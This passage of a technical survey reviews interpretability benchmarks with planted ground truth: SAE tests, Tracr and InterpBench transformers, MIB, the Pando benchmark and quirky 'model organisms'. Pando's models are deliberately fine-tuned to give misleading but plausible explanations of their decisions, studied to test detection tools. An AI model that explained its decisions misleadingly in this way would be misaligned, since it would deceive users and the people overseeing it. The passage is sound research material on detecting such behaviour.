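| Sparse probing, single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, single rare features | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. Its main fault is that its scores saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single common features, although the SAEs' true recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

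Targeted probe perturbation followed recovery more closely on rare features than on common ones, the opposite of what it should do. Spurious correlation removal looked acceptable with 10 latents, but it still ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation with recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the planted data. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on both metrics also fell during training when 500 latents were removed.

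Two other common substitutes can't be tested this way. Causal editing requires a real language model, and automated interpretability, in which a language model describes each latent and then predicts when it is active, requires real text. Benchmarks with planted directions include neither, so the comparison with random baselines is more informative for these two scores.

### Directions only

All these generators plant features as straight directions. Their results therefore apply to linear encodings in superposition and don't show how an SAE would handle a nonlinear one, such as the country feature in the BlueDot puzzle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present straight directions as a best case for SAEs. If a design fails when every feature is a direction, curved features can't explain the failure. They name curved features as a possible extension of their dataset but warn that scoring them would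 be difficult.

A score that compares latents with true directions doesn't work for a feature stored on a circle, because a circle has no preferred directions. Suppose the feature is the time of day, stored as the point (cos θ, sin θ) in a plane. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at once, but so can the same four latents rotated together by any angle.

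The number of latents isn't fixed either. If only one may be active at a time, seven evenly spaced latents capture about 94% of the squared length and 14 capture about 98%. Adding latents always increases this share, so an SAE with spare latents would keep dividing the circle into smaller arcs. An attribution method that scored latents one at a time would split the credit for the time of day among all of them. Averaged over the day, each of 14 latents would get about a fourteenth of the credit, and the feature could look as minor as the one spread over 100 units did.

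A fairer score would compare planes instead of directions, by checking whether the latents for the feature lie in the same plane as the circle. One BlueDot entrant similarly compared the plane from the gradients with the plane from the best probe. The score would also need a rule for deciding which latents belong together, which an SAE does not provide.

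## Known algorithms stored compactly or spread out in transformers

The SAE tests above planted directions that stored features, but no network computed anything with them. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, computes over several layers, so an experimenter can plant a whole algorithm in one and vary how it stores the algorithm's variables.

### One short program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. At each position in the text, a transformer's layers read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of this vector for each variable in the program.

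One of their programs computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first sets a variable, is_x, to 1 for each "x" and 0 for anything else. It then averages is_x over all positions up to the current one:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer computes is_x. An attention layer, which moves information between positions, takes the average. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. Ablating single dimensions works well here because zeroing the one for is_x makes every fraction zero.

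### The same program in fewer dimensions

Lindner and colleagues then compressed the residual stream with a single learned matrix, W. Each layer writes to a smaller space through W and reads from it through W's transpose. They froze all other weights and trained W to keep both the final output and every layer's output close to the original.

Six dimensions were enough for the fraction program. With eight, is_x, the fraction and the input marker for "x" mostly got separate dimensions, while the markers for the unused tokens disappeared. The position markers got overlapping directions, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time.

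After compression, one dimension can carry parts of several variables, so its score can't be assigned to any one of them. But W contains the direction for each variable, so the experimenter can still score each variable as a whole.

That answer key fails if compression changes the encoding. Another program sorts numbers by computing a target position for each. The compiled version has one dimension for each possible position and activates the one for the target. The compressed version still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled version. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed transformer seemed to store as a single number.

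The compressed and compiled versions run the same program, but the smallest unit that carries the variable differs, so patching experiments give different results. In the compressed version, patching one dimension can move a number from position 2 to position 4. In the compiled version, patching the dimension for position 4 leaves the dimension for position 2 switched on, so the network receives two targets at once.

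### Training a transformer to follow a program

Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and, before compression, no features share a direction. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used compiled programs as teachers for new transformers in *InterpBench*. Their collection has 86 of these new transformers, and they evaluated methods on 16 of them.

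The training swaps internal values between two runs. Suppose the fraction program reads "xacx" but receives the is_x values from "axxa", which are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its output becomes 0, ½, ⅔ and ½. The researchers assign one component of the new transformer (an attention head or an MLP layer) to is_x, make the same swap there, and train the transformer to match the program's output.

This doesn't stop the other components from interfering. For example, a network might implement a program that computes 3x + 2 by adding up three components. The first computes 3x + 2, as it should, and the other two compute x and −x, which always cancel. The output is correct, and swapping the first component has exactly the predicted effect. But if x is 1 and a swap gives the second component its value from a run where x is 5, the output changes from 5 to 9.

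Gupta and colleagues added a training step that swaps components outside the planned circuit and penalises any change in the output. For later models, they swapped a random half of these components at once, because a network could otherwise learn backups that take over when only one component changes.

The resulting weights resemble ordinary ones because gradient descent finds them. The training constrains only the effects of changing whole components, so a component can use any mix of weights that produces the right effects. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared weight histograms using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained transformer was 6.87 for the compiled version and 0.16 for the new one. Despite the similar weights, the team says the models have too few features to show superposition because each performs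 only one task.

How well the planted circuit accounts for the model's output also depends on the kind of intervention. In the fraction model, swapping any one component outside the circuit changed the output by 0.05 or more in at most 9% of cases. But replacing all of these components with their average values left no outputs within 0.05 of the correct answer and 84% within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. The training allows outside components to contribute a constant, and replacing many at once can also push the network into states that did not occur in training.

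### The same task, concentrated or diffuse

One model in the collection learned a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary".

In the planted model, swapping a component in the circuit changed the answer between 48% and 100% of the time, while swapping one outside it changed the answer at most 0.1% of the time. In GPT-2, the averages were 2.8% for components in the known circuit and 0.9% for the others, excluding the first MLP layer, whose role is unclear. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may spread the computation across components or have backup components. Their method for training the planted model penalises both, which makes its circuit easier to find by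 testing one component at a time.

### Searching for the circuit

The methods under test give each connection between components a score. Gupta and colleagues compared five:

- ACDC patches connections one at a time, working backwards from the output, and removes those with little effect.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two runs.
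- Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components.
- Its edgewise version learns a mask over connections.

EAP's estimate for a connection from component u to component v is

(aᵤ − aᵤ′) · ∂m/∂aᵥ,

where aᵤ is u's output on the normal input, aᵤ′ is its output on the other input, aᵥ is v's input, and m measures the preference for the right answer. This is gradient times input with the other run as the baseline.

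The team used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of the BlueDot probes, to score how well each method ranked connections in the circuit above the rest. They report the results mainly as plots, but also give the chance that one method's score on a random task beats another's, counting ties as half. For ACDC, that chance was 91% against EAP, 74% against node masks, 56% against integrated gradients and 54% against edge masks. The difference between ACDC and integrated gradients was not statistically significant.

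Only ACDC has a direct comparison between compiled and trained versions. It usually found the compiled circuits at least as accurately as the trained ones, with five exceptions when scored on connections. The evidence for the other methods is less direct. Earlier tests on a few tasks, some with compiled transformers, found subnetwork probing about as good as ACDC, but ACDC was clearly better on the trained models. The earlier tests also used circuits that researchers identified by hand, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

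Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models and suggest that training to perfect scores may have caused them. If so, EAP would fail for the same reason the gradient fails on the saturated sum, and averaging gradients along a path would help as it does there. EAP's poor result would then partly reflect how the team planted the circuits.

### One planted model among twelve tests

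Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), mostly on ordinary language models. The benchmark includes one transformer with a planted circuit, trained on indirect object identification (IOI) with an approach inspired by InterpBench. The other eleven task-model combinations in its main circuit comparison have no known circuit.

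For ordinary models, MIB keeps only the highest-scored connections and sets the rest to their values from a different input. It measures how much of the model's original preference for the right answer remains, then averages the distance from 100% over many circuit sizes, so a perfect score is 0. The table shows AUROC for the planted model, where higher is better, and this average distance for two ordinary models, where lower is better.

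| Method | Planted model | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, patching in average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, patching in learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EAP, integrated gradients from the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP, integrated gradients at each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
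| Similarity of connected vectors, no patching | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution to single neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching, which EAP only approximates, did best on GPT-2 and worst on the planted model. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it tests each connection separately. Using too few examples would normally add noise and move the score towards 0.5, so it doesn't easily explain the score of 0.28. EAP was the weakest method in InterpBench but did slightly better here than the version with integrated gradients from the inputs, so gradients don't fail on all planted transformers.

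The planted model's ranking of the ten methods has a rank correlation of about zero with GPT-2's ranking and 0.65 with Qwen's, while GPT-2's and Qwen's rankings have a correlation of 0.47. These figures are rough because there are so few methods, and exact patching strongly affects them. GPT-2 and Qwen, both ordinary models, also disagree about which methods work on the same task, so the correlations give no reason to treat the planted model as the outlier.

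The benchmark's organisers later invited new methods, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Combining several methods helped. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen, averaging four methods reduced the best distance from 0.05 to 0.04. But the paper reports no planted-model score for any of the new circuit methods, so its results show that the new circuits reproduce behaviour well but not whether they contain the right connections.

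### Neurons or connections

The table also lets us test whether scoring dimensions separately makes a spread-out feature look negligible, as it did for the feature spread over 100 units. EAP scores a connection by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, so the score combines the credit for all the dimensions the connection carries. Neuron attribution uses the same kind of product but ranks each dimension separately (MIB calls any single dimension a neuron).

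With the plain gradient, switching from neurons to connections cut the distance from 0.38 to 0.03 on GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.15 on Qwen. Keeping the neurons and switching to integrated gradients cut it to 0.27 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen. On the planted model, changing the unit raised AUROC by 0.43, and changing the formula raised it by 0.32. The unit therefore mattered at least as much as the formula in all three models.

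The way MIB measures circuit size somewhat exaggerates the difference between connections and neurons. A neuron counts as a share of every connection leaving its component, including those the task doesn't need, so neuron circuits can't be as small. But connections also scored higher in most tests on another MIB metric, which rewards parts that push the model towards the right answer. On IOI in GPT-2, connections with integrated gradients from the inputs scored 1.85, against 0.76 for neurons with integrated gradients. Neurons scored higher in only a few tests, such as multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where they scored 1.87 against 1.05.

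### Learning the direction

A connection is still a coarse unit, because it can carry many variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method one BlueDot entrant used, looks for the directions that carry just one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. For a single direction d of length one, it replaces the activation h with

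h + (d·h* − d·h)d,

where h* is the activation from another run. Only the component along d changes. For the feature spread over 100 units, this swap transfers the whole value, while patching one unit transfers 1% of it.

To find d, the researcher needs a hypothesis about the algorithm. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Replacing its carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS adjusts d until swaps like this produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The share of swaps that do is called interchange intervention accuracy. The researcher usually also chooses how many directions to use, although a version called Boundless DAS learns the number, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains.

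Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other ways to locate a variable. For neurons and SAE latents, they learned a mask that selects which ones to swap. They also tried swapping the entire activation. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer.

| Unit | Position of the right choice, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 |
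|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (DAS) | 77 / 93 | 75 / 85 | 54 / 65 | 31 / 35 |
| Selected neurons | 63 / 84 | 66 / 71 | 47 / 58 | 33 / 43 |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 / 65 | 64 / 72 | 38 / 55 | 32 / 44 |
| Entire activation | 44 / 77 | 48 / 62 | 35 / 45 | 29 / 35 |

These results all come from ordinary models, so nobody knows whether the variables exist in the form the researchers assumed. Mueller and colleagues regard the Gemma results on the carry variable as no better than chance and suggest that the model may lack this variable or store it nonlinearly.

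DAS usually ranks first, but it is the only method that learns its units from the hypothesis, so its lead combines the effect of using directions with the effect of training on the swaps that the benchmark scores. Comparing neurons with SAE latents is cleaner because the same procedure selects both. The latents did no better overall, even though SAEs are supposed to find more meaningful units.

The neurons' good results don't contradict the 100-unit example, because the mask can select as many neurons as it needs. However, selecting many neurons can also transfer other variables. The entire activation is too large a unit to swap. Swapping it always transfers the position of the right choice, but also the chosen letter and everything else at that point, so the answer often differs from the prediction.

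In the follow-up competition, one team added nonlinear steps to DAS. On Llama, the average rose from 75% to 84% for the continent and from 58% to 70% for the country. A simple squashing function did about as well as a version trained with an additional MLP. The carry score did not improve (53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS), so this test does not support the idea of a nonlinear carry.

Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't have, as nonlinear probes can. A transformer with a known variable planted in a known set of directions would test for this directly. InterpBench can't yet provide one because its training assigns variables to whole heads and layers. Gupta and colleagues suggest training on smaller subspaces as a next step.

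## Decision rules trained into a language model (Pando)

The planted transformers above each learned one small task from scratch. *Pando* plants its rules in a pretrained language model, Gemma-2-2B-instruct, which has a full vocabulary and many features that nobody planted. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. They tested whether attribution methods and other tools for looking inside a network help predict those decisions.

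### One rule and three kinds of explanation

Each model decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a movie, or whether a request violates a policy. The input is a short text with ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. The rule is a decision tree whose depth is the number of fields it uses, from one to four. Every path through the tree tests each of those fields once, and each test splits the inputs that reach it roughly in half. A tree of depth d therefore has 2ᵈ endpoints, or leaves, which inputs reach about equally often.

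One example from the policy scenario uses a decision tree of depth three. In the input, oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is 90 out of 100. The user is unauthorised and has a trust score of 22, the request has a complexity of 85, and four more fields describe the situation. The tree first checks oversight. Because oversight is low, it checks logging, and because logging is off, it checks whether the risk is above 70. It is, so the answer is "yes". The other seven fields never affect the tree's answer, whatever the input.

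The researchers trained a third of the models to add a faithful explanation, which in this case is low oversight, missing logs and a risk above 70. They trained another third to give the correct answer with a misleading explanation, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. For the same input, the misleading explanation is an unauthorised user, a complexity above 80 and a trust score below 50. All three claims are true of the input, so a user who checked them would find nothing wrong. The researchers trained the remaining models to answer only yes or no.

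The team trained each model on 100,000 examples made from about 1,000 sentence templates. They kept a model only if it was more than 95% accurate in a format not used in training. There are 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and explanation type.

### Why the test needs an agent without tools

The agent uses two other language models to predict each fine-tuned model's decisions from ten examples and one tool's output. GPT-5.1 writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of predictions that match the fine-tuned model's decisions, and guessing would give about 50%.

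An agent that scores 78% with gradients may have learned nothing from them, because ten examples already reveal a lot about a simple rule and some models will state their rule if asked. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder: an internal tool can get credit for information available from questions and answers alone. They therefore include an agent that sees only the ten examples. Another agent also sees how the model continues its answer after "yes, because" or "no, because".

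The paper gives an upper limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Let Acc* be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The last term, conditional mutual information, measures how much the tool reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. A perfect user never does worse with the tool, and does better only to the extent that it provides new information about the decision. If the explanation contains the full rule, the information term is zero and no tool can help.

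The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer. A tool can improve the predictor's accuracy only by changing the probability of "yes", and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the size of that change. Under this limit, even 0.006 bits of new information per decision would allow a gain of 4.7 percentage points.

The bound also applies only to the best possible predictor. A real agent can benefit from a tool that merely helps it make better use of the ten examples. The GPT-5.1 agent in *Pando* had room to improve in this way. On models without explanations it scored 75.0%, while a simple program given the same examples scored 77.1%. The program sampled 200,000 decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the examples and combined the predictions of the rest by vote. It had an advantage because it was designed with the knowledge that the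 rule was a tree.

### Gradients and relevance patching

The team tested 18 agents. The gradient agent's tool takes the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" and computes its gradient with respect to each input token's embedding, the vector that represents the token. A field's score is the sum of the gradient lengths for its tokens.

Relevance patching, or RelP, changes how the gradient is calculated. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, start from the same estimate as EAP, which multiplies the difference between an activation on two inputs by a gradient. They keep the difference and replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):

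score = (a′ − a) · ρ,

where a is the activation on the original input and a′ is the activation on the other one.

To calculate ρ, the method treats some parts of the network as constants, including the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation layers. This can help with activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that outputs x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −0.75, the output is about −0.17 but the slope is almost zero, so gradient times input gives x almost no credit. If Φ(x) is treated as a constant, the slope is 0.23, and multiplying it by −0.75 recovers the whole output.

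Another rule halves the gradient wherever two signals are multiplied. For the product x₁x₂, this assigns each input half the output, as integrated gradients and the Shapley value do, whereas gradient times input assigns each the full output.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 sentence pairs from the indirect object task, in eight language models. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for the RelP estimates. The improvement was smaller for attention layers.

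*Pando* appears to use only the modified gradient, because Zhong and colleagues list the tool as "RelP-modified gradients" and describe no second input. Its results are therefore evidence about the propagation rules, not about patching. RelP was also not the best method when Arora and colleagues scored single components on the circuit tasks in MIB. It averaged 0.26, which was better than gradient times input (0.15) but well below integrated gradients with ten steps (0.47). *Pando* did not test integrated gradients.

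The remaining tools read the model's internal state in other ways:

- The logit lens applies the model's output weights to earlier layers, to show which words each layer favours.
- The SAE agent gets the latents with the largest gradient-based scores, each with an automatically written description.
- Circuit tracing produces a graph of how such latents influence one another and the answer.

### Results by depth and explanation

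The table shows percent accuracy on the new inputs, with 90% confidence intervals. Each column heading except the last names what the agent got in addition to the ten examples. The last column shows the accuracy of the tree-voting program. The four depth rows are for models without explanations, and the last three rows average over depths.

| Models | RelP | Gradient | Model's own explanation | Nothing | SAE latents ranked by gradient | Logit lens | Circuit tracing | Tree-voting program |
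|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 96.6 ± 1.5 | 96.6 ± 2.0 | 97.0 ± 1.8 | 94.4 ± 2.8 | 94.1 ± 2.9 | 94.6 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 4.0 | 97.3 ± 1.2 |
| Depth 2 | 90.4 ± 3.4 | 87.7 ± 4.1 | 87.1 ± 4.4 | 83.9 ± 4.9 | 81.3 ± 5.0 | 82.8 ± 4.8 | 79.2 ± 5.2 | 86.6 ± 3.9 |
| Depth 3 | 70.9 ± 3.3 | 68.5 ± 3.2 | 64.2 ± 3.5 | 64.5 ± 3.4 | 65.9 ± 3.1 | 64.6 ± 3.5 | 65.0 ± 3.3 | 66.2 ± 3.2 |
| Depth 4 | 60.8 ± 2.3 | 58.6 ± 2.5 | 57.3 ± 2.2 | 57.2 ± 2.1 | 58.0 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 2.2 | 57.2 ± 2.2 | 58.2 ± 2.2 |
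| No explanation | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 77.1 ± 2.2 |
| Faithful | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 76.3 ± 2.2 |
| Misleading | 78.7 ± 2.1 | 77.6 ± 2.2 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 | 75.5 ± 2.2 | 75.5 ± 2.3 | 78.5 ± 2.1 |

When models explained themselves faithfully, reading the explanation gave the best average, 81.8%, although its interval overlaps with RelP's. The agents with internal tools did not see the explanation, so the experiment compares using a tool with reading an explanation, whereas the bound is about using a tool in addition to an explanation.

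Reading misleading explanations lowered the agent's accuracy to 73.1%, and its rules included irrelevant fields from the false explanation more often than expected by chance. Agents with internal tools showed no significant bias of this kind because they never saw the explanations.

RelP and plain gradients beat the agent without tools in all three conditions, by 2.6 to 6.4 points. None of the other internal tools beat it by more than half a point. Circuit tracing did worse than the agent without tools, by 1.7 points without explanations and 2.3 points with faithful ones.

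These leads are small relative to the confidence intervals, and the intervals for plain gradients and the no-tool agent overlap in every condition. But each interval covers both easy and hard rules, and all agents worked on the same models and examples, so an interval for the difference between two agents would probably be narrower. The paper doesn't report one. The tree-voting program is a stronger baseline than the no-tool agent. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it beat plain gradients in two conditions and came within 0.2 points of RelP when explanations were misleading.

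RelP's lead over plain gradients also depends on the text format. On car models without explanations, RelP scored 80.7% and gradients 76.8% in the main experiment. When the team trained and tested models on plain lists of field names and values, gradients scored 77.9% and RelP 76.8%.

At depth four, all the agents in the table scored between 56.6% and 60.8%. These scores are low mostly because ten examples cover too few of the tree's leaves, which has little to do with attribution. Even an agent that knew all four fields and every threshold would still need the examples to learn the answer at each leaf. Ten random examples would reach about 7.6 of the 16 leaves on average, and the agent would have to guess at the others, so its expected accuracy would be about 74%.

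The field score, the F1 between the fields in the agent's rule and the true fields, is therefore a better guide to attribution at this depth. On models without explanations, RelP's field score fell from 98.6% at depth one to 56.7% at depth four, while the no-tool agent's fell from 92.5% to 34.0%. RelP's lead in field score grew from 6 to 23 points, although it led by only 3.6 points in accuracy at depth four. At that depth, 81% of the fields the RelP agent named were correct, but it found only 46% of the true fields.

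Extra examples can make up for not having a tool like RelP. On models with misleading explanations or none, RelP's lead in accuracy was about 10 points with only three examples, and it shrank as the number of examples grew.

### What the tools respond to

To find out why most tools didn't help, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores without the agent. They used 80 car models and the five fields with two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition). They calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from which field was scored, which value it had, and whether it was in the rule. For SAEs, a field's score came from latents whose descriptions mention that field.

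| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| SAE latents, most active | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE latents, active here but rare overall | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE latents ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Fuel economy, a numerical field outside this analysis, had an average raw RelP score of 3.4 in models that ignored it and 18.1 in models that used it. By contrast, descriptions of the latents that were active here but rare overall mentioned a car's condition 110 times on average when it was irrelevant and 123 times when it mattered. They never mentioned colour, whether or not it mattered. An agent would already know that the text is about a car in some condition, and it would learn nothing more from these descriptions.

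Pando also measures how often a tool gives a field a higher score in a model that uses it than in one that doesn't. Over all ten fields, the average was 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for gradients and about 0.50, or chance, for the logit lens and every SAE variant. RelP's advantage over gradients is much smaller by this measure than in the table. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, not their size, and plain gradients vary enormously in size.

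Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track the decision, while the other tools mostly track how the model represents the task. This fits the logit lens and some of the SAE variants, but not the latents ranked by gradient, where the three sources together explain less than 1% of the variation. The descriptions of these latents hardly ever mentioned a car field, and one of the top latents in a published example was described as "code structure and related programming concepts".

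That agent also used gradients, so the useful information must have been lost between the gradient and the written description. The latents may not match the fields, or the descriptions may be poor. *Pando* can't distinguish between these faults because, unlike the tests of SAEs on planted directions, it doesn't measure whether latents recover true directions.

### Why gradients do better here

Gradients lead in *Pando* even though they failed on several of the planted encodings above. These results are compatible because the failures often came from conditions that *Pando* removes. Its gradient score is a length, which is never negative, so positive and negative slopes can't cancel when the agent averages over examples, the way they did for the product rule. *Pando* also draws the field values at random and adds no noise to the labels, so no field can act as a suppressor the way background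 pixels did in XAI-TRIS.

The tool takes the gradient of the network, whose raw scores for "yes" and "no" change smoothly, so the gradient can be nonzero even where the decision tree is flat. The tree itself is flat almost everywhere. Raising the risk in the example from 90 to 91 doesn't change its answer, so its exact gradient there would be zero. Using raw scores also avoids the rounding problem that made the gradients of probabilities vanish in the tabular tests.

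The network can still be flat in places, and this seems to be the case in one published example, where the model's rule about cars depends only on fuel economy. On the three inputs shown with a "no" answer, fuel economy had by far the highest RelP score, between 29.6 and 43.1. On the two shown with a "yes" answer, it ranked fourth or lower, and all the scores were small. A benchmark that scored each explanation separately would count those two as failures. *Pando* gives the agent all ten explanations, and fuel economy averaged 20.7, compared with 9.8 for the next field.

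*WOMBAT* (2026) tests attribution methods on models that detect known patterns in molecules, and its results show the same mix of overall success and local failure. Gradient-based methods and a version of SHAP clearly beat two perturbation-based methods designed for graphs. But for one pattern, integrated gradients gave more credit to a carbon atom outside the pattern than to the NH₂ group that belonged to it. The carbon atom's credit accumulated close to the model's decision boundary.

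The tasks also differ. In XAI-TRIS, a method must find the right pixels among 4,096, whereas in *Pando* it must find a few fields out of ten, and the experimenter has already worked out which words belong to which field. The lead in *Pando* is also only relative to the other tools, since even with plain gradients the agent found just 39% of the true fields at depth four.

### Limits of the design

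*Pando* varies how many fields interact, but nobody knows how the fine-tuned models encode them. A model might represent "oversight is low" along one direction, across many units, or in a way that overlaps with other features. A deeper tree also has more leaves to learn. The fall in accuracy from depth one to depth four therefore can't show that any method works worse on a particular encoding. Showing that requires knowing the geometry, as we do for the country feature in the BlueDot puzzle.

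The fields are also unusually easy to locate, because each appears as its own words in the text. In *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a personal account of the project, one of the researchers gives this as a reason to trust the negative results more than the positive ones. The negative results also have a weakness, because the team took the SAEs and circuit tracers from the original Gemma model and did not adapt them to the fine-tuned copies.

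The score depends heavily on the language model that reads the tool's output. In another published example, the rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and the attribution scores correctly ranked those three highest. GPT-5.1, which was told to start with a simple rule, wrote one that left out horsepower, and accuracy was 75%. Circuit tracing may be affected more, because its graphs ran to about 200,000 tokens even after the team had cut them down.

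In an automated research experiment, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, try 78 ways of improving the tool-using agent over about 25 hours. Two lines of advice telling GPT-5.1 to start simple added 0.6 points, almost as much as the 0.8 points gained by switching from gradients to RelP. The final version combined RelP with the model's own explanation. It beat plain RelP by only one to two points, mostly within the confidence intervals. Quick tests on four models were noisy, with the same code scoring 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another.

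All the results come from one model with about two billion parameters, which the team chose partly because SAEs and circuit-tracing tools already existed for it. Fine-tuning only on the decision task may also leave unusually readable traces. To check this, the team mixed ordinary web text into the training data for 60 car models. RelP and gradients still led, at 87.0% and 85.9%, compared with 78.4% with no tool. But the logit lens also beat the no-tool agent, by 4.4 points, so its failure in the main experiment may depend partly on how the team trained the models.

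## Do the results carry over to real models?

People mostly use attribution methods to understand models without planted features. A planted benchmark could support three claims about those models: that methods that fail on planted features will fail in practice, that methods that succeed on them will succeed in practice, and that the ranking of methods will stay the same. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, if planted features are easier to find than natural ones, failures will tend to carry over but successes won't.

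Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state the conditions under which an interpretability finding transfers. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse requests, the experiment shows an effect on the prompts tested but does not establish one on new kinds of prompt. For planted benchmarks, the conditions include how the feature got into the network, how the network encodes it, and what question the attribution is used to answer.

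### The same quirk, planted in different ways

A model organism is a language model trained to show an unusual behaviour so that researchers can test whether their tools detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, to examine how much the training method affects such tests. Each has one of three harmless quirks: it repeats false facts about baking cakes, favours Italian dishes, or mentions submarines whenever the topic is military.

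Some models learned their quirk from example conversations, some from documents that mention it indirectly, and some from preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. For each method, the team trained one version on quirk data alone and another on quirk data plus an equal amount of unrelated data. For a seventh version, designed to be more realistic, they worked the quirk into the preference data from OLMo's original training.

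A quirk that appears more often is easier to notice, so the team adjusted the training until it appeared about equally often in each version. They then applied four techniques. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens, which *Pando* also tested, turns activations into words, and the Jacobian lens adds a correction for changes between layers. Steering adds the average difference between the quirky and original models' activations, to test whether the quirk appears in unrelated text.

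The team also used the quirky models as teachers for distillation, training clean models of the other type on their answers. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers did, but the activation oracle identified it 2.5 times less often on average.

| Models | Quirk identified by activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All directly trained | 41.1% |
| Realistic preference training only | 10.8% |
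| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Retraining the submarine models on newly generated text, with nothing else changed, also generally made the quirk harder to detect at the same rate of behaviour. Reshuffling the data hardly changed the scores, which suggests that luck in training doesn't explain the differences. However, the team tried reshuffling only on the cake models, which were already hard to read.

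Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because their training text has an unnatural style. A student model learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it may never pick up that style.

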